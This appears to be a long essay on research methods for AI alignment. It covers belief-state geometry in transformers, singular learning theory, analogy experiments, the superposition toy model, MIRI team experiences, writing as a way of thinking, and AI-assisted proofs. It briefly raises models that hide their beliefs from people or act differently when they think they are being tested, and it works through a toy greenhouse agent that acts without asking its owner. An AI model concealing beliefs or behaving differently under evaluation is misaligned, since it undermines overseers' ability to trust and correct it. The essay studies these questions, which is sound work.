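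What the observer needs is a belief state, a list η of probabilities for the process's hidden states. If T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another, then on seeing x the observer updates to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Plotting every belief state the observer can reach gives a shape, which for some processes is a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain this shape.

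They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional internal activity to the correct beliefs. The mapped activity formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data they hadn't used to fit the map. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point. In a second process, where many belief states imply the same next symbol, distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances inside the network, compared with only 31 per cent for distances between next-symbol predictions.

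These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Two years later, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-source language models long sequences from 40 processes. A linear map recovered the belief states from every model's activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Changing the activity to represent an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, so the models apparently use this information. The smallest model gave weaker results on some tests. Shai is also an author of this paper, so it isn't an independent replication. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports similar beliefs in a model trained on more realistic text, though they were noisier than an ideal observer's.

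The prediction has held up well, but in all of these experiments the researchers chose the hidden states themselves. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary human writing, and Shai and colleagues expect there would be too many for a transformer to represent without compressing them.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory in statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

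A model with d parameters has λ = d/2 if its loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum. If two parameters u and v have loss (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The settings with loss below ε therefore form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A single parameter with loss u⁴ has zero curvature at the minimum but λ = 1/4, so λ can reflect constraints that curvature misses.

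The theory predicts that, among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the smallest λ. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to analyse which algorithm a network will learn. People don't train networks by Bayesian inference, so whether the prediction holds for trained networks is an empirical question. Researchers have found that estimates of λ mark distinct stages of learning in small transformers, and have since applied the methods to models with billions of parameters.

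In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether singular learning theory adds anything to ordinary curvature. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model, matches brackets. First they found the parts of the model used for this task by interfering with them and seeing what changed. Then they measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training, and calculated what curvature alone would give.

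Changes in total curvature correlated with changes in a component's causal effect (median correlation 0.51), but largely because both followed a trend shared by the whole model. Total curvature is also an ordinary measure that doesn't require singular learning theory. A count of constrained directions, which is conceptually closer to λ, was more specific to individual components, but it didn't track the growth of a component that already belonged to the bracket-matching circuit. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating λ at this scale moves the parameters so far that the model's predictions change.

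This result comes from one model on one task, which the model gets right only about 60 per cent of the time. Still, it leaves singular learning theory in a weaker position than computational mechanics. The theory has given researchers useful measurements, but it is unclear how much of their value in large models comes from the part that is new.

### Why people miss distant analogies

To borrow from another field, a researcher first has to think of it, and laboratory experiments suggest that this is the hard part. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

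Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Only small groups can pass safely along the mined roads, so he divides his army and has the groups converge along different roads. In experiments that Gick and Holyoak published in 1980 and 1983, about 10 per cent of people found the converging-rays solution without a story, and about 30 per cent did after reading a story like this one. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50 per cent succeeded. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that such a gap shows that people have trouble retrieving the analogy by themselves. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

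Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people use an analogy without prompting much less often when it comes from a different domain and looks different on the surface. Having already failed at the problem may help. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who got stuck on an insight puzzle and then met a relevant cue used it without a hint. But Gick and Holyoak had also tried presenting the story between two attempts at the problem, and far fewer people used it without a hint than with one.

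An analogy can also mislead in its details. The mines threaten the general's own army, while the rays threaten the patient's tissue, so the army and the rays don't play quite the same role. Gick and Holyoak found less transfer when the two problems differed more. In the laboratory, the hint is always right, but a researcher told to "try physics" may work for a year before finding out that the suggestion was wrong.

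Other experiments concern representational change, in which people solve a puzzle by dropping an assumption about it. In 1999, Günther Knoblich and colleagues gave people false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and asked them to correct each one by moving one stick. Most people find it easy to turn IV = III + III into VI = III + III. They have more trouble with IV = III − I because they assume that only the numbers can change. The solution is to move a stick from the equals sign to the minus sign, which makes IV − III = I.

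Naming the assumption isn't always enough to solve the problem. In the nine-dot puzzle, people must join a square grid of dots using four connected straight lines, which requires drawing outside the square. In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people to draw outside the square, and most still failed. Likewise, Garrabrant knew that causal graphs were the problem but still had to invent a replacement.

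### Bringing in people from other fields

If the difficulty is retrieval, it makes sense to recruit somebody who already knows the other field. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) runs programmes that bring such researchers into AI safety. Shai and one of his co-authors were affiliated with PIBBSS when they published the belief-state result, as was Magdalena Wache when she worked on factored space models. Another of Shai's co-authors, Paul Riechers, had already published on computational mechanics.

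In June 2024, PIBBSS, Apart and Simplex held a hackathon on computational mechanics, and Shai and colleagues cite two of its results. One participant found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks. Another built a transformer by hand that solved one of the prediction tasks perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The hand-built transformer showed that doing well on the task doesn't require a linear representation, so finding one in trained transformers was a real discovery.

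These examples show that such programmes can produce results within a borrowed framework. Nobody seems to have compared their participants with similar researchers who worked elsewhere, so we can't tell how much the programmes added.

### When the new language only restates the problem

Many reframings restate a problem correctly but make it no easier to solve. For example, someone might notice that a language model's activations are vectors and propose studying alignment with linear algebra. But every neural network's activations are vectors, so this observation doesn't distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones.

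To test for this, the researcher can write down, in the old language, a question that the old formalism couldn't answer, such as "Does X come before Y?" After the translation, they should be able to answer it in the old language too. If the new theory makes an empirical prediction instead, there should be some result that would have refuted it, as the absence of the fractal would have refuted Shai's.

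The researcher should then try the simplest existing method on the same question. For example, Ji and colleagues calculated what curvature alone would give, and Balcells and colleagues checked whether next-symbol probabilities could explain their results. The researcher should also make this comparison with existing theories. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning researchers had arrived at the same notion of state as computational mechanics, so a specialist in that field might have made a similar prediction. Computational mechanics had the advantage of letting researchers calculate the exact shape to look for.

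### Drifting towards what the tools can do

A borrowed theory may answer real questions, but not the researcher's. Someone who wants to know whether a model is hiding what it believes might take up computational mechanics, which works best when the hidden states are few and known. They would then be tempted to study one small process after another, because each gives a clear result. Wentworth made a similar complaint about MIRI's use of proof systems.

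A researcher can guard against this by writing down the original question before learning the new tools. Before each new piece of work, they can ask whether the result could change what they do about that question. They have drifted if it could not. When Shai and colleagues ran their first experiment, a negative result would have been a good reason to give up on the approach. Testing a forty-first process on the same six models probably wouldn't change what a researcher does next, but testing whether a model's internal beliefs can differ from its statements to people might.

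## Quick experiments on conceptual questions

A probe experiment is a small, quick experiment that a researcher runs to learn which of two ways of thinking about a question is right. The researcher writes down both, works out a situation in which they predict different things, and builds the version of that situation that takes the least work. Most of the advice on doing this comes from researchers' own experience, but readers can check one of the best-known examples with simple algebra.

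### Before there is a hypothesis

Often the researcher doesn't yet have two clear views to compare. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, divides a project into four stages in *How I think about my research process* (2025). The researcher chooses a problem (ideation), tries to gain information (exploration), tests specific hypotheses (understanding), and turns the results into claims that would persuade a sceptic (distillation).

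Researchers might start by asking what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat, and later ask whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. An experiment can answer only the second question. Nanda thinks that finding the right kind of question is often most of the work of exploration, and that a precise hypothesis can come easily after that.

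He also thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are exploring but believe they should already be testing hypotheses. They expect to have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they don't. He advises them to run many imperfect experiments, plot the data in different ways and keep asking, "am I getting enough information per unit time?" In *My research process*, the next essay in the series, he recommends starting with quick and dirty experiments and, like Steinhardt, finding out as early as possible if a direction is doomed.

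Nanda wrote this for people who study the insides of neural networks, a field where experiments can be very quick, and he warns that it may not suit everyone. Someone who wonders what it would mean for an AI to keep the same goal has no obvious data to plot. But Nanda's way of designing experiments may still help them. He imagines that a hypothesis is true, works out what else would then be true, and looks for a consequence he could check.

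### Two features in one dimension

Interpretability researchers had a conceptual problem of this kind around 2022. They hoped that each neuron in a network would stand for one feature (a property of the input, such as a curved line in a picture). Some neurons did, but many responded to several unrelated things. One possible explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. But a purely linear network does best by storing only as many features as it has dimensions and dropping the rest.

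Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether superposition could happen at all. They made up data in which each feature xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to recover the original as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They also trained a version without the ReLU. If neither network had stored extra features, they could have dismissed the superposition hypothesis.

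The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature and drop the second, or store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. In the second arrangement, with b = 0, it outputs ReLU(h) for x₁ and ReLU(−h) for x₂. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, it recovers both exactly, but if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, it returns 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3.

Suppose the two features are equally important and each is independently active with probability p. If the network drops one, the best constant output for that feature is its average, p/2, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If the network stores both, it makes errors only when both are active. Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

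| How often each feature is active | Error from storing one | Error from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| One time in ten | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both features is better than dropping one whenever p is below 4/7. Without the ReLU, storing both has twice the error of dropping one, however rare the features are. So the two ways of thinking lead to different predictions, and the difference depends on how sparse the features are.

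The trained networks' behavior was consistent with this calculation. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network with a ReLU stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. The linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

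Mathematicians already knew that a space can hold many nearly perpendicular directions, so it was not very surprising that overlapping features could be recovered. Nobody had clearly shown, however, that ordinary training would find such an arrangement. The finished paper has 16 authors and many further experiments, but anyone can reproduce the pentagon in an online notebook.

### What has changed since 2022

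Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". But according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, their result prompted efforts to separate the overlapping features in real models with a technique called dictionary learning. Those efforts have found many features that are easier to interpret than single neurons, and changing some of them changes a model's behaviour. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

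Theorists have also worked out more of the hypothesis's implications. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that, if few enough features are active at once, one layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, and the next layer can still read them easily. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the 2022 network but makes all the features equally important.

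One part of the original picture now looks incomplete. The features in the toy data were mostly independent, so any overlap between them was noise for the ReLU to remove. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of network on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of text. When words often appear together, the network can use one to help recover another. For instance, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so an overlap between them adds useful information.

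When Prieto and colleagues compressed the words into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the training penalised large weights. In another run, the months of the year formed a circle. Researchers had seen clusters and circles in real language models, but the 2022 account hadn't explained them. The account was easy to correct because its assumptions were precise, so Prieto and colleagues could keep the network and replace the data.

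Interpretability as a whole has gone less well than this example might suggest. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field, in which people deeply and reliably understand what an AI is thinking, is probably dead. The toy network helped researchers understand one obstacle, but it couldn't show whether they would overcome the others.

### Kwa's two side projects

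Thomas Kwa had a very different experience on the MIRI team. In the dialogue published by Bird Concept and colleagues, he says the lack of concrete problems frustrated him, and he asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas. One was to get a white-box system, whose workings people can read, to solve Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to tell what "it" means. The other was to understand how neural networks do style transfer, changing the style of something while keeping its content.

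After a few months without much progress, Kwa went back to Soares for advice. Soares said he didn't see how either project was relevant, but had thought they might not be totally useless if Kwa felt excited by them. As Soares remembers it, Kwa said the work "felt very fake", and Soares replied that if he saw a way to solve alignment through experiments on a small language model, he would be running them himself.

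Both projects were concrete, but it is hard to say what the result of either would have taught Kwa about alignment. Building a readable system that solved Winograd schemas would have shown him that such a system was possible, but not whether it would make an advanced AI's goals easier to understand. If he had failed, it might only have been because he used the wrong method.

Soares had hoped the projects would teach Kwa, then a beginner, to follow his own curiosity. Nanda agrees that exploration should eventually feel like play, but he tells beginners not to worry about this because it depends on well-calibrated intuitions that take time to develop.

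### Writing down what each outcome would change

The two cases suggest a test. Before running a probe, the researcher writes down each foreseeable outcome, which belief it would change, and what they would do differently. If no outcome would change what they believe or do, the experiment isn't a probe, though it may still be useful practice.

The outcomes also have to be likely enough to matter. Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two views, A and B. By Bayes' rule, after seeing a result x,

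Pr(A | x) / Pr(B | x) = Pr(x | A) / Pr(x | B).

A researcher who thinks views A and B are equally likely might run a difficult experiment that has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if A is true and a 5 per cent chance if B is true. A success would raise the researcher's confidence in A to 80 per cent, but the experiment will fail seven times in eight, and a failure would lower it only to 46 per cent. An easier experiment, with chances of 90 and 10 per cent, would leave the researcher 90 per cent confident in A if it succeeded and 90 per cent confident in B if it failed. Kwa's projects resembled the difficult experiment because he was likely to make little progress whatever was true about alignment.

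A researcher can apply this too strictly. Nanda says that, during exploration, most of one's probability should usually go to "something I haven't thought of yet". A person who demands a firm prediction for every experiment might never look at the data that would suggest a better hypothesis. For an experiment that takes an afternoon, it seems enough to write down which question each outcome would lead to next. The longer the experiment, the more specific these notes should be, and a researcher who has learned nothing after several weeks should reread them.

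The test also doesn't show whether a belief matters for the safety of future AI. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda starts from what it would take for advanced AI to go well. He chooses an aim, such as making models believe that nobody is testing them, then finds a stand-in task he can study today. If he has chosen the right task, working on it gives him feedback on whether his research has produced anything useful.

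### Data or better concepts

Kwa came to think that interpretability researchers might need new data more than further thought about existing data. His example was von Neumann and DNA, which he had heard from David Bau, an interpretability researcher. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out from first principles how life works. Von Neumann got as far as digital heredity, which allows errors to be corrected, but Crick, Franklin and Watson needed crystallography data to find the structure of DNA. On this account, almost all later progress in biochemistry was empirical too. Kwa added that theory alone hasn't enabled biologists to design bacteria whose descendants can survive only on cellulose, and he doubted it would help much in designing an agent that will only ever want to make diamonds.

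A commenter called aysja objected that this leaves out Erwin Schrödinger. In 1944, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, Schrödinger argued that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal". It had to be stable like a crystal to preserve information, but its structure couldn't simply repeat, because a repeating structure couldn't encode the information. Watson and Crick both credited him with ideas that guided their search. Another commenter doubted the reasoning, since DNA in cells isn't a crystal, but predicting a stable, non-repeating structure still helped researchers know what to look for.

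Aysja argued more broadly that researchers need at least a rough theory to know which facts to collect. She had studied neuroscience and had once tried to find out whether the human cortex uses much the same algorithm throughout. She learned almost nothing from the enormous literature on the structure of the cortex, because nobody knew how the structural differences related to what the cortex does.

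Kwa largely accepted this for young fields. He said he must have forgotten Bau's mention of Schrödinger. He also tentatively withdrew his claim that relativity would have been easy to discover with more data. He had thought the hard part was finding the Lorentz transformations, but Lorentz had those by 1904, and it still took Einstein to turn them into special relativity in 1905.

In Kwa's revised view, deconfusion, data collection and experiments all have diminishing returns, and a field should invest in whichever is the bottleneck. Physics and biology once lacked theory, but he thought they now mostly lacked experiments and engineering. He wasn't sure where AI stood. People are confused about basic concepts such as agency, which suggests the field is young, but engineers have built impressive systems without a theory of those concepts. He thought alignment would need theory even if building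 the systems did not.

Superposition fits aysja's side of the argument better than Kwa's. Neuroscientists had told Kwa that recording every neuron would revolutionise their field. Researchers could already do this in artificial networks, but they still needed an idea of what the neurons might be doing before they could build a network to test it. The idea alone, though, wouldn't have shown that training produces superposition. For a pre-formal problem, then, more data is probably most useful when somebody has chosen it to distinguish between two ideas, even rough ones.

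### Coding agents make probes cheaper

Experiments have become much easier to run since Kwa's argument with aysja in 2023. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, used to explore a new idea by building something crude himself or asking a student to run a short experiment. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer after a few days of computing time, with almost no human effort.

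*Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* reports a similar judgment from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that coding agents went from basically not working to basically working in December 2025. One critic replied that their capabilities hadn't changed at all, and another person answered that they had become much less trouble to use. These are impressions, and none includes an estimate of how many hours an agent saves on a typical probe.

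Agents may also help less with experiments than with ordinary programming. *You and your research agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, says most agents are designed to develop software, partly because there is far more training data for that than for running experiments. Anthropic found that agents don't replace knowledge of the subject, and that people who understand it better get more good work out of them. Karpathy likewise thinks agents still need a person's direction and taste.

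If a probe takes an afternoon of attention instead of a month, a researcher can reasonably run one that is much less likely to change anything. With a current agent, Kwa might have learned within days that his side projects felt fake, though he would still have had to think of a better project.

Quick experiments can also keep people working within a bad framework. *How AI could slow scientific progress* warns that AI-based modelling may prolong reliance on flawed theories by rewarding accurate prediction over understanding. For example, a researcher who assumes that each neuron stands for one feature can now ask an agent to label every neuron in a model, and may get a plausible label for each without testing the assumption.

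## Writing and explaining as ways of thinking

A researcher who assumes that each neuron stands for one feature may not notice the assumption until they try to write it down. Then they have to choose between "every neuron" and "some neurons", and decide what counts as a feature. When they try to explain how the rest of the network uses the neuron, they may find that they don't know. If they reread the page a week later, they can check it for mistakes almost as if someone else had written it, which is hard to do with a thought that keeps changing. The evidence that this way of working helps comes mostly from people's accounts of their own experience, though psychologists have found in controlled experiments that explaining can hinder people as well as help them.

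### Starting with a premature answer

In *Learning By Writing* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how he forms opinions on unfamiliar topics. He picks a claim that would be important if true, reads one to three prominent pieces on it, and writes down what he thinks long before he feels qualified to. He states his view boldly and tries to rebut every objection, an attempt that "generally fails almost immediately".

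One claim he investigated was that human life has gradually and consistently got better. His first draft said that the best data came from the last few hundred years, that hunter-gatherers had been very violent, and that earlier times probably fitted the same trend. Then he listed the draft's weaknesses. All his charts came from books that might be biased, he had only skimmed the critics, and he had considered little about hunter-gatherers' lives besides violence.

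Karnofsky's draft also helped him decide what to read next. He had written that a huge number of charts showed recent improvement, so checking any one of them was unlikely to change his mind. His claim about hunter-gatherers was much weaker, so he read about that and then wrote the opposite case, in which hunter-gatherers had got important things right and agriculture ruined them. He now thinks both drafts were wrong. After several more rounds, he concluded that violence among hunter-gatherers was high but probably got worse after the development of agriculture, before eventually declining. He shows a draft to other people only when he can no longer easily find problems with it himself.

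This seems to contradict Maier's advice to delay proposing solutions. Someone who proposes an answer early may start defending it, and Karnofsky tries to avoid this by attacking his own draft and switching sides. He admits that switching is one of the hardest steps. Someone who finds it hard to give up a written position would probably do better to describe the problem first, as Maier's groups did.

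Karnofsky finds the process exhausting, though he has since recommended some "useful vices" for getting through it. He can't predict when he will finish, and about half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts. One reader who reviewed his essay two years later still liked the method but had never tried it. The method also relies on existing literature. On a pre-formal problem, there may be none on the draft's weakest point, and the researcher will have to work through a toy case instead.

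### One sentence in three drafts

Suppose a researcher begins with this sentence:

> An AI should keep its goal as it learns more about the world.

It is hard to disagree with, partly because it isn't clear what would violate it. The AI's plans have to be able to change, or there would be little point in learning. So what should stay the same? One answer is the value that the AI gives to each state of the world:

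> When an agent replaces its model of the world with a more detailed one, it gives each new state the same value as the old state it belongs to.

Imagine an agent that looks after a greenhouse. Its first model has two states, warm (worth 1) and cold (worth 0). Later it learns to tell a greenhouse warmed by a heater from one that is on fire. Under the second draft both are worth 1, because both belong to the old state "warm". The draft is now precise enough to have a counterexample. Does keeping the goal mean keeping the old numbers, or doing what the owner meant by them? If it means the latter, the agent has to find out what the owner meant, and the researcher can ask whether it would bother:

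> A greenhouse agent that isn't certain whether its owner would approve of a fire will ask before starting one.

We can check this by putting in some numbers. Say the heater is broken and the greenhouse is cold, which is still worth 0. A fire is worth 1 if the owner approves and −10 if not, and asking costs 0.2. Let p be the agent's probability that the owner approves. Then the expected values are

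- start the fire at once: p − 10(1 − p)
- ask, and start it only if the owner approves: p − 0.2

If p is 0.9, starting the fire without asking comes to −0.1 and asking comes to 0.7, so the agent asks. If p is 0.99, they come to 0.89 and 0.79, so it starts the fire without asking. The third draft is therefore false, which leaves the researcher with the narrower question of how to stop the agent from becoming too confident about what its owner wants.

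The calculation also assumes that the agent will act on the answer, so the agent has to predict its own later choice. Jeremy Gillen ran into this difficulty while patching his Bayes-net agent, because he wanted it to learn more without "changing what the goal means". In the dialogue published by Bird Concept and colleagues, he says Peter Barnett pointed out that the agent didn't seem able to plan to acquire evidence. Fixing that required the agent to model its own future planning, one of the problems behind earlier work such as logical induction. Gillen says the exercise produced no insights new to other people, but afterward he understood why that work was needed. Potential problems had usually felt small and patchable to him until he wrote out a tiny, very concrete version.

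The third draft covers much less than the first. For example, it doesn't apply to an agent whose new model has no states that correspond to "warm" or "cold", which was de Blanc's problem. It makes sense to keep the first draft at the top of the page to show how much the later ones leave out.

### Explaining to one listener

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which Abram Demski posted in 2019, offers advice for people working alone or in small groups. In a group, everyone lists what they are confused about or don't know how to do. Anyone who can't think of a question should assume they know how to solve the whole problem, and describe the solution until they get stuck. A person working alone writes down everything they think they know or don't know, without worrying whether it is true or even meaningful. Then they go back and try to turn each item into something definitely true or false.

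The guide recommends that a group discussion be mostly between two people at any moment, a "transmitter" who tries to convey an idea and a "receiver" who tries to understand it. The receiver repeats the idea in different words, or draws a diagram for the transmitter to correct. The receiver also looks for at least two interpretations of the idea and asks a question that distinguishes them. In the greenhouse example, the receiver might ask, "Do you mean that it keeps the same numbers, or that it does what the owner wanted?" Anyone else should speak less than about 10 per cent of the words, and should watch for moments when the two agree on something that neither understands. A language model can also act as the receiver.

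The guide advises receivers not to criticise an idea before the transmitter has fully expressed it, even if they can already see a fatal flaw. They should first help the transmitter find the intuition behind it, which may still be useful. Once there is a firm proposal, they should try to break it, for example by following its implications until one is absurd, as with the burning greenhouse.

MIRI says that much of its progress happens in roughly this way, and that writing up a result properly often adds to the author's understanding. MIRI doesn't compare groups that follow the advice with groups that don't. In the guide, it also advises people to follow whatever interests them, including mathematics that seems irrelevant. Doing so may keep a conversation lively, but it won't show the group whether it is still working on the original problem.

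### Experiments on explaining

Educational psychologists use the term self-explanation for explaining new material to oneself. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 69 effect sizes from studies that prompted learners to do this. On average, the prompts improved results by 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with prompts did better than about 71 per cent of learners without them. According to The Psychologist, the learners usually wrote their explanations, and explaining helps people realise what they don't know.

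The benefit of self-explanation depends on the task. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports effects from the same meta-analysis of 0.79 for studying text and 0.48 for solving problems. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on immediate tests, but much less evidence that the gains lasted or that the method worked in classrooms.

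Other experiments suggest that putting thoughts into words can impair insight, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In a 1993 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and colleagues, summarised in *Getting Insight by Talking to Others* (Kiyokawa and Dienes, 2019), verbalising reduced the share of insight problems people solved by 25 percentage points, compared with about 5 for other problems. In 2010, Ken Gilhooly and colleagues found a fall of only 4 points, from 57 to 53 per cent, and no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of problem.

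That second result is inconclusive rather than a failed replication. Kiyokawa and Dienes calculated a Bayes factor of 0.92 for it, which means the data are almost as probable if there is an effect of a plausible size as if there is none. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving* (Kiyokawa and Dienes, 2020) reanalysed earlier studies with Bayes factors and concluded that some had been wrong to report no effect. Those studies may just have been too small to detect one, so their error doesn't show that the effect is real. The published report is a one-paragraph abstract that gives no average size for the effect.

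Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) found a much larger contrast in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*. They gave 60 students a drawing of a deer made from five lines and asked them to make it look in another direction by moving one line. Of those who worked silently, 57 per cent succeeded, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked through their approach. Another 60 students had to replace letters with numbers to make a sum correct, and talking raised the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent. Each figure comes from 30 people and a single problem, and the experimenters reminded anyone who went quiet for 15 seconds to keep talking, a pressure few researchers work under.

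The 2019 experiment by Kiyokawa and Dienes tested something closer to keeping research notes. People tried for five minutes to arrange four pieces into a T, wrote for three minutes, then got a hint and ten more minutes. Three of the 11 who wrote a record for themselves solved the puzzle, as did five of the 12 who wrote advice for others, and eight of the 11 who wrote about their hobbies. The groups were tiny, and the experimenters had told the hobby group to take a break, so that group may have done better because of the break, not because writing notes hurt the others.

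It may matter who the explanation is for. *Verbalization Toward Others Facilitates Insight Problem Solving*, an experiment in which 321 people worked on short mathematical problems, found that explaining to others helped. Timing may matter too, because people may find it easy to explain an insight they already have but hard to describe what leads up to one. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, 189 people thought aloud while solving five matchstick equations. Those whose equations all needed the same trick talked more as they improved, and often named the type of problem they were working on.

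Neither line of research tests what an alignment researcher does. In both, somebody already knows the answers and can mark them. The experiments didn't have anyone write about an open question for weeks or measure whether writing led to a better question. The results are compatible with a rule of thumb to write down what you believe and have tried, but not to force yourself to narrate while looking for a different way to see the problem.

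### When few people may hear the idea

The MIRI team of 2022–23 shared its work with few people because of its secrecy rules, so it heard Buck's objections only near the end. Thomas Kwa had hoped that Soares might understand failure modes that everyone else was neglecting, but ARC was already thinking about them.

Gillen thought the rules were basically reasonable. Kwa would have preferred to work openly until the team started producing impressive results, and then go private, because he thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. His plan depends on noticing when to go private, since a team can't take back what it has published. A more cautious team could share its ideas in confidence with one or two trusted outsiders during the first month.

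Explanations inside the group didn't always work either. By Kwa's account, Soares once tried to explain that an AI might fail to learn a property its designers were training it to have. He said that Kwa could be trained to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves and still be unable to beat grandmasters. Kwa found the analogy unhelpful. A listener could have tried restating it, but Kwa says that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought people had misunderstood him, and that the team learned to express less disagreement. Kwa himself was afraid to raise all of his objections.

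### Writing for an audience

A researcher who publishes ideas will hear from more critics, but may also start to write more about the flaws in other people's approaches and less about new ones. On a forum such as LessWrong, criticism is usually easier to write than a new approach, and easier for readers to discuss because they already know the work being criticized. Some people in the field complain that most posts by alignment theorists are criticism, although nobody appears to have checked this by counting the posts.

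Criticism can be a good way into a problem. Gillen and Harwood began by checking someone else's proof about natural latents, then worked on the conjecture themselves. But a person can write many sound criticisms without ever making a claim of their own that might be wrong. The field guide suggests asking "What are my questions in this field?" instead of asking what the field's open questions are. Someone who posts regularly could also count how many of their last ten posts contain a claim about their own problem that a reader could refute.

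## Using AI models on a stuck problem

A language model could have done the two lines of arithmetic that refuted the third draft about the greenhouse, but only the researcher could say whether that draft was still about what they had in mind when they wrote the first. Before taking a stuck problem to a model, it helps to ask, for each part of the problem, how anyone would find out if the model's answer was wrong. In the camera example, a short calculation can check whether a rule that treats d and h alike could ever return d. A model's answer about whether an AI that reports d is honest enough to trust is just another opinion, because no calculation can check it.

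The evidence about exact questions is good because it is mostly mathematics that anyone can check. For research more broadly, the evidence is two recent studies of AI agents and a few first-hand accounts.

### From a statement to a checked proof

Someone who has an exact claim but no proof can write the claim and its definitions in Lean, as Lorell did for natural latents, and ask a model for a Lean proof. If the proof fails, Lean reports where, and the model revises it until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out. Because Lean checks the proof, the person doesn't have to trust the model or follow the argument.

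They do have to read the theorem's statement. Suppose the theorem is that every safe agent accepts shutdown, but the definition of "safe" accidentally includes two conditions that no agent can meet at once. Then no agent is safe, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it. Something similar may have happened with an AI system's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports an allegation that the disproof fails because it used a group with an infinite centre, and the conjecture excludes such groups.

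Models are especially well suited to finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, so a model can discard any number of failed attempts, and the person has to check only the one that seems to work.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map doesn't fold or crush space near any point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether such a map must have an inverse that is also polynomial. Several mathematicians claimed proofs, but others found subtle errors in every proof.

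On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map that shows the answer is no. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(1 + 3u), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

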